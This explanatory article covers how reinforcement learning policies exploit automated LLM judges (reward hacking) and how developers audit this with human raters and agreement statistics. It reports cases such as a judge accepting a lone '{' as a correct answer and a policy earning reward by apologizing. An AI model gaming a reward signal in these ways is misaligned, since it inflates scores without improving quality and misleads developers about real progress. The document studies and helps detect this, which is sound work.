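# Using human raters to check whether reinforcement learning has exploited an automated judge

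## How a model's score becomes the reward, and how its errors are exploited

In reinforcement learning, a system makes an attempt and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Developers of large language models use this method to turn a model that predicts text into one that answers well. Sometimes an ordinary program can compute the reward by running code against tests or comparing a result with the known answer. No such program can grade a summary, a short story or a piece of medical advice, and people cannot grade the tens of thousands of answers that even a small training run produces. So developers have another model do the grading.

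The model in training is the *policy*, and the model whose score serves as its reward is the *judge*. Every judge makes mistakes, and some of them favour the policy. When the average score rises, the answers may have improved, or the policy may have moved towards answers that the judge overrates. *Reward hacking* of a judge means raising its score by exploiting its errors instead of improving the output. The score alone cannot distinguish reward hacking from real improvement, so developers use a *human audit*, in which people rate a sample of the policy's outputs and the developer compares their ratings with the judge's.

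### From a score to a change in the policy

In a small experiment reported in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy on maths problems for 300 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and the judge accepted or rejected each answer. GRPO takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score of the eight answers to that problem, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, called the answer's *advantage*, determines how strongly the update makes the policy more or less likely to produce that answer.

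If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). This is about 2.5 when the judge accepts one answer and about 0.5 when it accepts six, so a lone success on a hard problem moves the policy far more than one success among many. The advantage doesn't depend on why the judge accepted an answer, so a wrongly accepted answer also gets about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted. In the experiment, policies came to exploit their judges only on hard problems.

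### What kind of model does the judging

The classic judge is a reward model. People pick the better of two answers, many times over, and developers use these choices to fit a model that gives each answer a single score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual assumption behind the fit, which is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores two points higher than B, people should therefore choose A about 88% of the time.

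A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions to grade an answer, say from 1 to 5, or to choose between two. It needs no extra training, but such judges favour certain styles, longer answers and answers in particular positions in the prompt. According to *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), these biases have led many developers to fine-tune judges for the job. A judge can also work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that it checks one by one. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer names the warning signs and gives the right dose.

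The information given to the judge also matters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) defines a reference-free judge as one given the prompt and the answer, and a reference-based judge as one also given a correct answer to grade against. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge without a reference measures how plausible an answer is, not whether it is correct. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a method that gave judges a stronger model's output as a reference beat reference-free judging by 6.8 percentage points across 11 judges.

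Giving a judge the correct answer does not make it safe to train against. One experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small language model to grade school-level maths problems and gave it the correct answers. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy on test problems peaked early. Lyu and colleagues also gave their judges the correct answer, and one judge still accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems.

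### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is what the developer wants the judge to measure. Nobody observes it directly, so people's verdicts and known answers serve as proxies. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the judge graded the same answer again, and it averages to about zero over many answers. Bias is the remaining error, the points an answer gains or loses for features that do not make it better. Known examples include length, flattery, a fixed format and praise of the answer within the answer. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy earned high rewards by apologizing,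 until training collapsed.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which removes any bias that is the same for every answer. Bias that differs between answers to the same prompt remains, and it can change which answer the update favours. For example, a judge might score a plain answer of quality 7 correctly but add 2 points to an answer of quality 6 because it opens by announcing how thorough it is. The scores are then 7 and 8, and the update favours the weaker answer.

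Over a whole run, this is how the averages might come out on a ten-point scale:

| | Judge's score | True quality | Bias | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | |
| After, honest gain | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | all of it |
| After, mixed gain | 8.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | half |
| After, reward hacking | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | none: quality fell |

The developer sees only the column of scores, and it reads 8.0 in all three cases.

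Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays flat or falls. The last row fits that definition. The mixed gain does not, because quality rose by one point, but a developer who reported a two-point improvement would still be overstating it by a factor of two. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly, as any drift towards answers whose high scores lack correspondingly high utility. An audit has to catch the mixed case under either definition. That case is probably harder to notice than the last row, since the answers do look better than before.

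Random error alone can make the score rise faster than the quality of the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the case in which the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the rise in score comes from better quality. Quality never falls under these assumptions. For that to happen, the link between score and quality has to weaken or reverse as training goes on.

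### Why a fixed test set misses the errors

Before using a judge, developers usually measure its agreement with people or a trusted grader on a fixed set of answers that were not optimized against the judge. This *static agreement* can be high even when the judge is easy to exploit.

The main reason is that training shifts the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data. A reward model typically learns from answers written by the starting policy, and its test set comes from the same source. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the test set has no counterexamples. Past some length, longer answers stop being better, but a policy rewarded for length will still produce them.

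Collecting more data from the starting policy may not make a reward model accurate for later policies. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will fit the answers it was trained on at the expense of others. Even with unlimited data from the starting policy, the best fit for that policy's answers is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which each answer is a point on a plane and its true quality is the height of a hilly surface above that point. A tiny reward model ranked points well near the start, but its ranking got worse as the policy moved away, and the true quality of the policy's answers rose for a while and then declined.

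Judges lose some accuracy when the kind of answers they grade changes, even without optimization against them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned judges on maths answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell modestly, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, in all nine combinations of model and training recipe. Optimization does more damage because it concentrates on answers that the judge scores too highly. A judge whose only error is accepting one odd string can score 99.9% on a test set where that string makes up one in a thousand answers, but it will be wrong every time if the policy learns to write only that string.

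Training can reinforce a pattern of wrong answers only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step. If 4% of a policy's 256 answers per step are a lone "{", a judge that accepts the string 63% of the time wrongly rewards about 6.5 answers per step, while one that accepts it 13% of the time wrongly rewards about 1.3. In their main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over, and in all 12 runs where a policy exploited its judge, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure.

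The two percentages belong to real judges, and the judge with the 63% was the more accurate of the two on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, policies exploited it in all three runs, and the less accurate judge in one of three. The original policy produced strings of this sort only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them during fine-tuning. This limits what the experiment shows about how often hacking occurs in practice, but the results still count against using static accuracy to decide which judge is safer.

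Experiments in creative writing found a similar result without planted flaws. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference judge on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak score from the same reference judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause, but the fixed set still favored the judges that usually trained policies with lower peak scores.

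### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how the damage grows with the amount of optimization. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as judges. They then trained policies against these judges and tracked both scores. The judge's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

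Their measure of how far a policy has travelled is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's probabilities over answers differ from where they began. For reinforcement learning, the gold score's gain over the starting policy followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α governs the early gain and β the later loss. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. If α is three times β, for instance, quality peaks at a distance of 7.4 and the entire gain has gone by 20. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak came later and stood higher.

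The curve shows both cases in the table. Before the peak, both scores rise, but the judge's score overstates the gain. After the peak, the judge's score keeps rising while quality falls, which is hacking as Wang and colleagues define it. A policy somewhat past its peak can still be better than the one training started from, so a model can have improved overall even though training has begun to exploit the judge. Saved copies of the policy from different points in training, called *checkpoints*, let a developer distinguish overall improvement from the start of exploitation.

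Later work has found the same rise and fall with newer judges. In one of the runs by Raychev and colleagues, the reference judge's rating of the policy, on a scale like the one used for chess players, peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. The judge used for training in that run had itself been given special training, which raised the accuracy of judges of its type and size from 60% to 83% on the fixed set. A policy trained against a version of the judge without that special training had a lower peak but was rated 542 at step 460.

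The peak also lies farther out when the reward model is trained on more human comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. The paper's experiments, which again use a large reward model in place of people, fit this closely. Because of the logarithm, a developer who wants to support twice the divergence has to go from, for example, a thousand comparisons to about a million.

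All of these curves come from settings where a second model stood in for true quality and could grade every checkpoint at almost no cost. A developer with a real judge and a real task sees only the judge's rising score. If the average goes from 6.0 to 8.0, the developer still doesn't know where on the curve the policy sits. Human raters have to measure quality, a limited number of answers at a time, to determine how much of the gain in score is a gain in quality.

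## The steps of a human audit after training

A developer who wants to know how much of a gain in score is real can give raters two tasks. In a *verdict comparison*, raters grade the same outputs as the judge, and the developer compares the two sets of grades output by output to find the judge's errors. In a *preference comparison*, raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, one from before training and one from after, without seeing the judge's scores. This tests whether people see an improvement.

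Preference comparisons and grades on the judge's scale can't replace each other. In the mixed gain described earlier, only half of the rise in the judge's score was real. Raters would probably prefer the newer answers, so a developer who ran only a preference comparison would conclude that training had worked. Only grades on the judge's scale would show that the judge now overrates answers by 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

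A verdict comparison can miss a decline when the judge uses a rubric, because the judge may check every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in ways that no criterion covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions and used other models in place of human raters. Even with a strong training judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the starting policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

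*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar reversal. Training raised a small model's rubric score on medical conversations from 26.6 to 32.1, but two model judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of pairs. On science questions, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a developer with only those two judges could not tell whether training had helped.

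### Choosing checkpoints and producing the outputs

An audit needs outputs from before training as well as after. Suppose raters find that the judge accepts 10% of the bad answers from the final policy. Without the earlier outputs, the developer can't tell whether training increased that rate or the judge had always made such mistakes.

Auditing intermediate checkpoints is also worthwhile. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, which used a weak training judge, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, although the training judge's score had kept rising until almost the end. An audit of only the first and last checkpoints would have found a real improvement but missed the decline over the last 250 steps. The researchers could evaluate 300 prompts every 25 steps because models did the grading. Human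 raters would have had to read 5,400 answers to cover the same 450 steps, so a human audit might add one or two intermediate checkpoints at most.

The developer should choose the checkpoints before seeing any ratings, since otherwise they may be tempted to report the one that happened to do well. *InfoMem* (2026), a project on training models to work through long documents, fixed its rule for selecting a checkpoint before comparing methods on the benchmarks.

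Every checkpoint should answer the same prompts. If the prompts differ, a change in the ratings may only mean that one set was harder. Most of the prompts should be new to the policy, so that memorized answers don't pass for better ones, and the developer should draw them at random. For *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, the researchers took the first 30 prompts in the test set. That is fine if the file is in random order, but a file sorted by topic or difficulty would give a sample of one corner of it. (There are good reasons to oversample some outputs deliberately, which is a different matter.)

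The policy should then produce its answers under the conditions the audit is meant to cover. Training usually rewards answers sampled with some randomness. If the audit always takes the policy's most likely answer, it can miss an exploit that appears in one of every twenty samples.

Ordinary bugs in an evaluation script can also inflate the apparent gain from training. *CogEvol* (2026) describes training models to write slides and interactive teaching pages. An early evaluation script sent the models a general template instead of the user's topic, and the models had become better at polishing the template. After the developers fixed the script, the apparent gain from two training runs shrank from 11.6 points to 4.8. Someone should read the exact prompts sent to each checkpoint before paying anyone to rate the answers.

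### Hiding the judge's verdict and the output's origin

Raters who see the judge's verdict tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators label the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a language model and others without. Those who saw the suggestions adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. The same model scored significantly higher when these labels were treated as the correct answers. In an audit, this effect would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

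Hiding the judge's verdict from raters may slow them down. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators marked the emotions in short texts, first by correcting a model's labels and later without seeing them. Working without the labels took about 50% longer and lowered agreement only slightly, so the researchers went back to showing them. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had an extra question to answer. Even if hiding the verdict does make rating take 50% longer, an audit has to accept the delay, because ratings that partly copy the judge are a poor test of it.

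The developer should also hide which checkpoint wrote each answer. Raters who know that an answer comes from the trained model may expect it to be better, particularly if they helped train the model. The usual precautions are to remove model names, shuffle the outputs and randomize which answer appears first in a pair. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) went further by hiring three students who had no connection to the study and did not know its topic.

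Blinding can fail when the trained model's answers are easy to recognize. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* wrote four times as much after training as before, and a rater would probably learn to recognize it within a few pairs. Asking raters at the end to guess which answers came from the trained model would at least show whether the blinding had worked.

### Collecting ratings and settling disputes

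The instructions have to define what raters are grading. If raters apply the judge's own rubric, each disagreement points to a criterion that either the judge or the rater misapplied. If they grade overall quality, some disagreements will also result from flaws in the rubric, and the developer has to work out the cause of each one. Asking raters to apply the criteria first and then grade overall quality makes these causes easier to separate. Raters also need the materials to check the work, such as sources for a factual claim or a working copy of a program.

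At least two people should rate each output independently. With only one human rating, a disagreement with the judge could mean that the judge erred, the rater erred or the question has no clear answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. One question had four possible answers about what happened to the disputed claim. On that question, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52 between the judge and the human labels and 0.54 between the two experts. The researchers concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions the question required.

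Unclear cases are only part of the explanation, though. Even where both experts had independently chosen the same answer, the judge gave that answer just 44.9% of the time, so it was also making errors of its own. When the researchers reduced the four answers to two, whether the model kept its claim or dropped it, agreement rose to 85.2%. They could not have separated the unclear cases from the judge's errors using only the first expert's labels.

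When raters disagree, the developer needs a rule for the final verdict, preferably one written down in advance. Three raters giving yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, but three ratings on a scale may all differ. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated a policy's outputs from 1 to 10 in 200 cases. The researchers used the majority score where two experts agreed and the median otherwise, so ratings of 3, 7 and 8 would become a 7. Keeping the individual ratings is also useful, because an automated judge that contradicts three unanimous experts is more clearly wrong than one that agrees with only the minority.

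A minimal audit can skip these steps. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, a single rater, who was an author of the paper, labelled each comparison, so there were no disagreements to resolve. The result may well be right, but this design could not reveal a mistake by the rater.

### Comparing the ratings with the judge

For yes-or-no verdicts, the developer sorts the outputs from each checkpoint into four groups: those that the judge and the human raters both accept, those that both reject, those that only the judge accepts (*false acceptances*), and those that only the raters accept (*false rejections*). The distinction between the last two matters because a policy can earn undeserved reward only from false acceptances. False rejections withhold reward from good answers, which slows training or steers it away from some of them.

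The judge has to be the one that gave the reward, with the same prompt and the same information. If the developer has changed the judge since training began, both checkpoints need new scores from a single version. *CogEvol* rescored every baseline whenever the reward changed. One policy's score on educational games had dropped by 9.7 points under an old judge that looked only at screenshots, but the drop was 36 points under a new judge that also used measurements of how the pages responded to input.

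The judge's scores are also noisy. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, took 16 answers to each of 100 prompts and had their judge score each answer ten times. Without extra checks by ordinary code, an answer's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time, so training could encourage an answer after one grading and discourage it after another. A single disagreement between the judge and a rater may therefore be noise. Having the judge grade each audited output several times shows which errors are stable enough for a policy to learn to exploit.

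### An audit of short factual answers

*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve language models' recall of facts. The trained models answered trivia-style questions with a single name or phrase and no written reasoning. The language model Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each answer was correct, and its verdicts served as both the training reward and the test score. The researchers recognized that reward hacking was a concern, because a model that had learned to fool the judge would also have done well on the test.

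For the audit they randomly sampled 200 outputs, 25 in each of eight cells. The cells covered every combination of two stages (before and after training), two sets of questions (Natural Questions and TriviaQA) and two families of policy (Qwen and Llama). People graded the answers, and the researchers compared their grades with the judge's:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 59 |
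| Both reject | 44 | 36 |
| Only the judge accepts | 0 | 0 |
| Only people accept | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement | 89% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues argued that the gains did not come from reward hacking. They reasoned that if the policies had learned to exploit preferences peculiar to the judge, people would have agreed with the judge less after training. Instead, agreement rose, and the judge never accepted an answer that people rejected.

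The second observation is more direct evidence, because hacking this judge would have required false acceptances. Agreement can rise for other reasons, and here it did not show that the judge accepted 14 more answers after training than before, while people accepted only 8 more. However, finding zero false acceptances among 80 rejected answers does not rule out a rare exploit.

The researchers also had five other models grade the same 200 answers, which is a useful and inexpensive addition. None of the five accepted an answer that people had rejected. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, was not used to compute the reward, yet its agreement with people rose from 87% to 93%, the same six-point rise as the training judge's. The rise was therefore not specific to the training judge, which fits the researchers' suggestion that training made the answers more definite and so easier to grade.

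The sample looks reasonably typical. The judge accepted 45% of the sampled answers before training and 59% after. On the full test sets, its acceptance rates for the same two families and two sets of questions average 41% before training and 53% after. Any developer can make this check using the judge's existing scores.

This was about as easy as a human audit gets, because the answers were a few words long and the judge saw the correct answer beside each one. Its instructions included an example in which a correct answer repeated several times was marked incorrect. For *InfoMem*, a hired student who also had the correct answers agreed with the judge on 99.5% of answers in one test and 96.8% in another. The work is also fast, and the three students in *Flaw or Artifact?* each checked 3,600 answers in about six hours, or one every six seconds. A judge that sees the correct answer can still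 fail, as the one that accepted a lone "{" did, but a rater who also sees it can easily spot that kind of failure.

Yang and colleagues do not report who the raters were, how many there were or how they settled disagreements. They also don't say whether the raters saw the correct answers, knew which outputs came from trained models or could see the judge's verdicts. The last omission matters most, because annotators readily adopt a model's suggestions. The counts combine both policy families, so a reader can't check whether the Qwen judge was more lenient with the Qwen policy. The audit also included no intermediate checkpoints.

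### Audits of open-ended outputs

Published audits tend to find larger differences between judges and people when answers are longer and no correct answer exists. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices such as taking up smoking. One model supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, measured how strongly the answers encouraged harm or, on political questions, flattered the user's views.

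The three researchers themselves rated 150 answers, 50 from each of three settings, on a scale from 1 to 5. They used the same definitions as the measuring judge and did not know which model had written each answer, when in training it was written, or what score the judge had given it. To measure how well the raters agreed with each other, they compared each rater with the average of the other two. They then compared the judge with those same averages. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.807 for the raters and 0.786 for the judge.

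The judge agreed with the raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another, but it was more lenient. Its average harm score was 2.5 in the setting where users asked for advice, compared with the raters' 3.3, and 1.7 in the therapy setting, compared with their 2.1. Eshuijs and colleagues concluded that the judge could track changes in harm during training but not its absolute level. This is reasonable if the judge's leniency stays constant as the policy changes. The audit does not test that assumption, because although they drew more of the answers from late in training, they reported agreement by setting and not by training step.

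It also tested only the judge that measured harm. People never checked the judge that supplied the reward. The researchers compared that judge only with another language model, and the two agreed poorly. An audit meant to detect reward hacking has to include the judge used to train the policy.

In *CogEvol*, the same system supplied both the reward and the test scores. A rater graded 128 teaching pages without seeing those scores. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.749, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the reward averaged 0.54 and the rater's grades averaged 0.25. The developers attribute this gap to the rater using the low end of the scale more. That may be true, but a lenient judge would produce the same gap, and they report no second set of ratings that could help distinguish these explanations. The sample also combined pages from a small model that had not yet had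 reinforcement learning with pages from a larger model, so it cannot show how agreement changed over a training run.

The developers learned more from generating whole courses with two trained systems and testing every interactive page by hand. The earlier system, trained against the judge that received only screenshots, produced 6 unusable pages out of 24. The later one, trained against the reward that also measured whether the controls worked, produced 3 out of 30. The prompts differed somewhat between the two rounds, and the samples are too small for a firm comparison. But the testers also found pages that mixed languages, a fault the reward had no term for, with 6 in the first round and 4 in the second.

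## Measures of agreement and where to set a threshold

A verdict comparison gives the developer four counts for each checkpoint. Most measures that combine these counts into one number treat an error that favours the policy and an error that hurts it as equally bad, and they also change when the answers get better or worse. Calling the judge reliable because such a number is above some conventional limit can therefore mislead.

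### Raw agreement and the two error rates

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs on which the judge and people give the same verdict. Two error rates determine it, together with the quality of the outputs. The *false acceptance rate*, FA, is the share of the outputs people reject that the judge accepts. The *false rejection rate*, FR, is the share of the outputs people accept that the judge rejects. Let q be the share of all outputs that people accept. The judge agrees with people on a share 1 − FR of those outputs and on a share 1 − FA of the others, so

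agreement = q(1 − FR) + (1 − q)(1 − FA)

The judge's acceptance rate, which is the score that the developer watches during training, has a similar formula:

score = q(1 − FR) + (1 − q)FA

Agreement can change with q even when the judge has become no better or worse. If the two error rates stay fixed, each extra point of q changes agreement by FA − FR points. A lenient judge with an FA of 20% and an FR of 5% agrees with people on 87.5% of outputs when half of the outputs are good, and on 92% when four fifths are. A harsh judge with the two rates swapped falls from 87.5% to 83% over the same increase in q.

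Training usually changes the error rates as well. This table gives invented figures for one judge before training and for two ways in which training might turn out:

| | People accept (q) | FR | FA | Agreement | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted, per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 10% | 85% | 45% | 5 |
| After, better answers | 80% | 5% | 20% | 92% | 80% | 4 |
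| After, no better answers | 50% | 0% | 20% | 90% | 60% | 10 |

In the second row, agreement has risen by seven points even though the false acceptance rate has doubled. The judge now wrongly accepts one in five bad answers, which gives a policy more to exploit if training continues. The number of wrongly accepted answers has still dropped from 5 to 4 per 100, because there are far fewer bad answers.

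The doubled rate might not come from exploitation. Suppose that 40 of the 50 bad answers before training were obviously bad and the judge caught all of them, while it accepted half of the 10 subtle ones. If training leaves 12 obvious and 8 subtle failures, and the judge still catches every obvious one and accepts half of the subtle ones, it accepts 4 of 20. Its false acceptance rate has risen from 10% to 20% only because training removed most of the obvious failures. A medical test can likewise look less accurate at a clinic where most cases are mild. Someone has to read the wrongly accepted outputs to find out which explanation is right.

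The last row is a clearer case. People accept half of the answers both before and after training, but the judge's score rises by 15 points. This is reward hacking in the strict sense of rising bias without rising quality. Agreement still rises from 85% to 90%, because the judge used to reject ten good answers per 100 and now rejects none, which outweighs the five additional bad answers it accepts.

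### How much of a gain people confirm

In the audit of short factual answers, Yang and colleagues took the rise in agreement as evidence against hacking. The last row of the table shows that this inference doesn't hold in general. The absence of false acceptances was better evidence.

Even so, it doesn't follow that the whole gain was real. For any two checkpoints,

judge's gain = people's gain + rise in false acceptances − rise in false rejections

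with everything counted per 100 outputs. The paper does not make this calculation, but its published counts are enough for it. The judge's gain was 14 and people's was 8. With no false acceptances at either stage, the other 6 points come entirely from false rejections, which fell from 11 to 5.

Those six points arose because the trained policy gave fewer correct answers that the judge failed to recognize than the starting policy did, not because the judge rewarded wrong answers. A policy might, for example, learn to give a city's official name instead of a nickname that a person would also accept. Some users may value that, but the researchers wanted to measure recall of facts, which it doesn't improve. On this sample, the relative improvement is 31% by the judge's verdicts and 14% by people's. The paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of about 27% across models and benchmarks,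 comes from the same judge.

The same accounting works for the five other models that graded these 200 answers:

| Grader | Accepted before | Accepted after | Gain | False rejections, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56 | 64 | 8 | |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the training judge) | 45 | 59 | 14 | 11, 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43 | 57 | 14 | 13, 7 |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 55 | 8 | 9, 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 59 | 9 | 6, 5 |
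| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 60 | 9 | 5, 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41 | 47 | 6 | 15, 17 |

If the answers had become easier to grade, as Yang and colleagues suggest, false rejections should have fallen noticeably for most graders. They fell by six for the training judge and for DeepSeek, hardly changed for three others and rose by two for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the policies may have learned to phrase answers in ways that the training judge is more likely to accept, and DeepSeek may be more likely to accept the same phrasing. With 100 answers per stage, all of these differences are uncertain, including the gap between 8 and 14. Even so, the human raters, GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash would give a developer a better single estimate of the improvement than the training judge would.

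### Correcting for chance

Two raters can agree often without looking at the outputs. If each of them accepts 90% at random, they will agree on 82%. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this kind of agreement:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is raw agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge accepts a share s of the outputs and people accept a share q, then E = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. For the audit of factual answers, kappa is 0.78 before training and 0.89 after.

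Kappa doesn't solve the problem in the invented table. It rises from 0.70 before training to 0.75 in the row where answers improved, and to 0.80 in the row where quality stayed flat and the policy gained from the judge's errors. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't distinguish false acceptances from false rejections.

Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. A judge with both error rates at 10% has a kappa of 0.80 when people accept half of the outputs. When they accept 95%, the same error rates give a kappa of 0.43, because two raters who accept nearly everything would often agree by chance. A developer whose training run had gone very well could therefore see kappa fall sharply and suspect hacking, even though the judge's error rates had not changed.

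*Krippendorff's alpha* covers more situations. It works with any number of raters, with scales as well as categories, and with missing ratings, so it suits an audit in which different people rate different outputs. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For two raters who give yes-or-no verdicts on N outputs, this becomes

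α = 1 − (2N − 1)m / (Y × Z)

where m is the number of outputs on which they disagree, and Y and Z are the total numbers of yes and no verdicts from both raters together. In Krippendorff's own example, two observers judge ten items and disagree on four. Of their 20 verdicts, 6 are yes and 14 are no. Alpha is therefore 1 − (19 × 4)/(6 × 14), or 0.095. The observers agree on 60% of the items, but that is barely better than chance.

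When raters grade on a scale, alpha also depends on how heavily it weights large disagreements. The nominal version treats a 1 against a 5 as no worse than a 4 against a 5. The interval version squares the distance, so the first disagreement counts sixteen times as much as the second. Krippendorff applies both versions to one small set of grades from 1 to 5 by four observers, and gets a nominal alpha of 0.743 and an interval alpha of 0.849. A developer who requires an alpha of at least 0.8 could pass or fail the same ratings by choosing between the versions, which is a good reason to specify the version before collecting any data.

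If a developer computes one alpha for three people and the judge, close agreement among the people can hide a judge that doesn't agree with any of them, because only three of the six pairs of raters include the judge. Comparing the judge with the people's combined verdict, as Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens did in their audit of harmful advice, avoids this problem.

### Agreement on outputs and agreement on averages

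For scores on a scale, developers often report a *rank correlation*. They rank the outputs once by the judge's scores and once by people's, and compare the two orders. Without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Rank correlation ignores leniency completely. If a judge adds two points to every output, the order stays the same and so does ρ.

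This is how the reward in *CogEvol* could have a rank correlation of 0.749 with the human rater even though its average was more than twice the rater's. The gap alone doesn't make the reward a bad training signal, because an algorithm like GRPO subtracts the group's average. It would be a problem if someone read the average reward as a measure of the pages' quality, or if the gap widened during training.

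A correlation over a mixed sample can also be high even when the judge cannot rank the answers that training compares. The 128 pages in *CogEvol* came from eight prompts, with eight pages per prompt from a small model and eight from a large one. Suppose the rater placed every page from the large model above every page from the small one. A judge that could tell the two models apart, but ordered each model's pages at random, would reach a correlation of about 0.75 on average, almost exactly the reported figure. Such a judge would be useless for training, since GRPO only compares answers from one policy to one prompt. The real judge was probably much better, but to confirm this, the project would have to report the correlation within each group of eight pages.

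Agreement with people isn't always the right target for a reward, because choosing the reward with the highest linear correlation can remove a defence against hacking. *CogEvol* gave a score of zero to pages whose controls did nothing, however attractive they looked. Of the 18 rated pages zeroed this way, the rater gave 13 a little credit for their appearance. Adding this rule and the other automatic checks to the model judges raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.741 to 0.749, but lowered the linear correlation from 0.715 to 0.675. The developers attributed most of that drop to the zeroed pages. They kept the rule because partial credit would have taught the policy to produce attractive pages that don't work.

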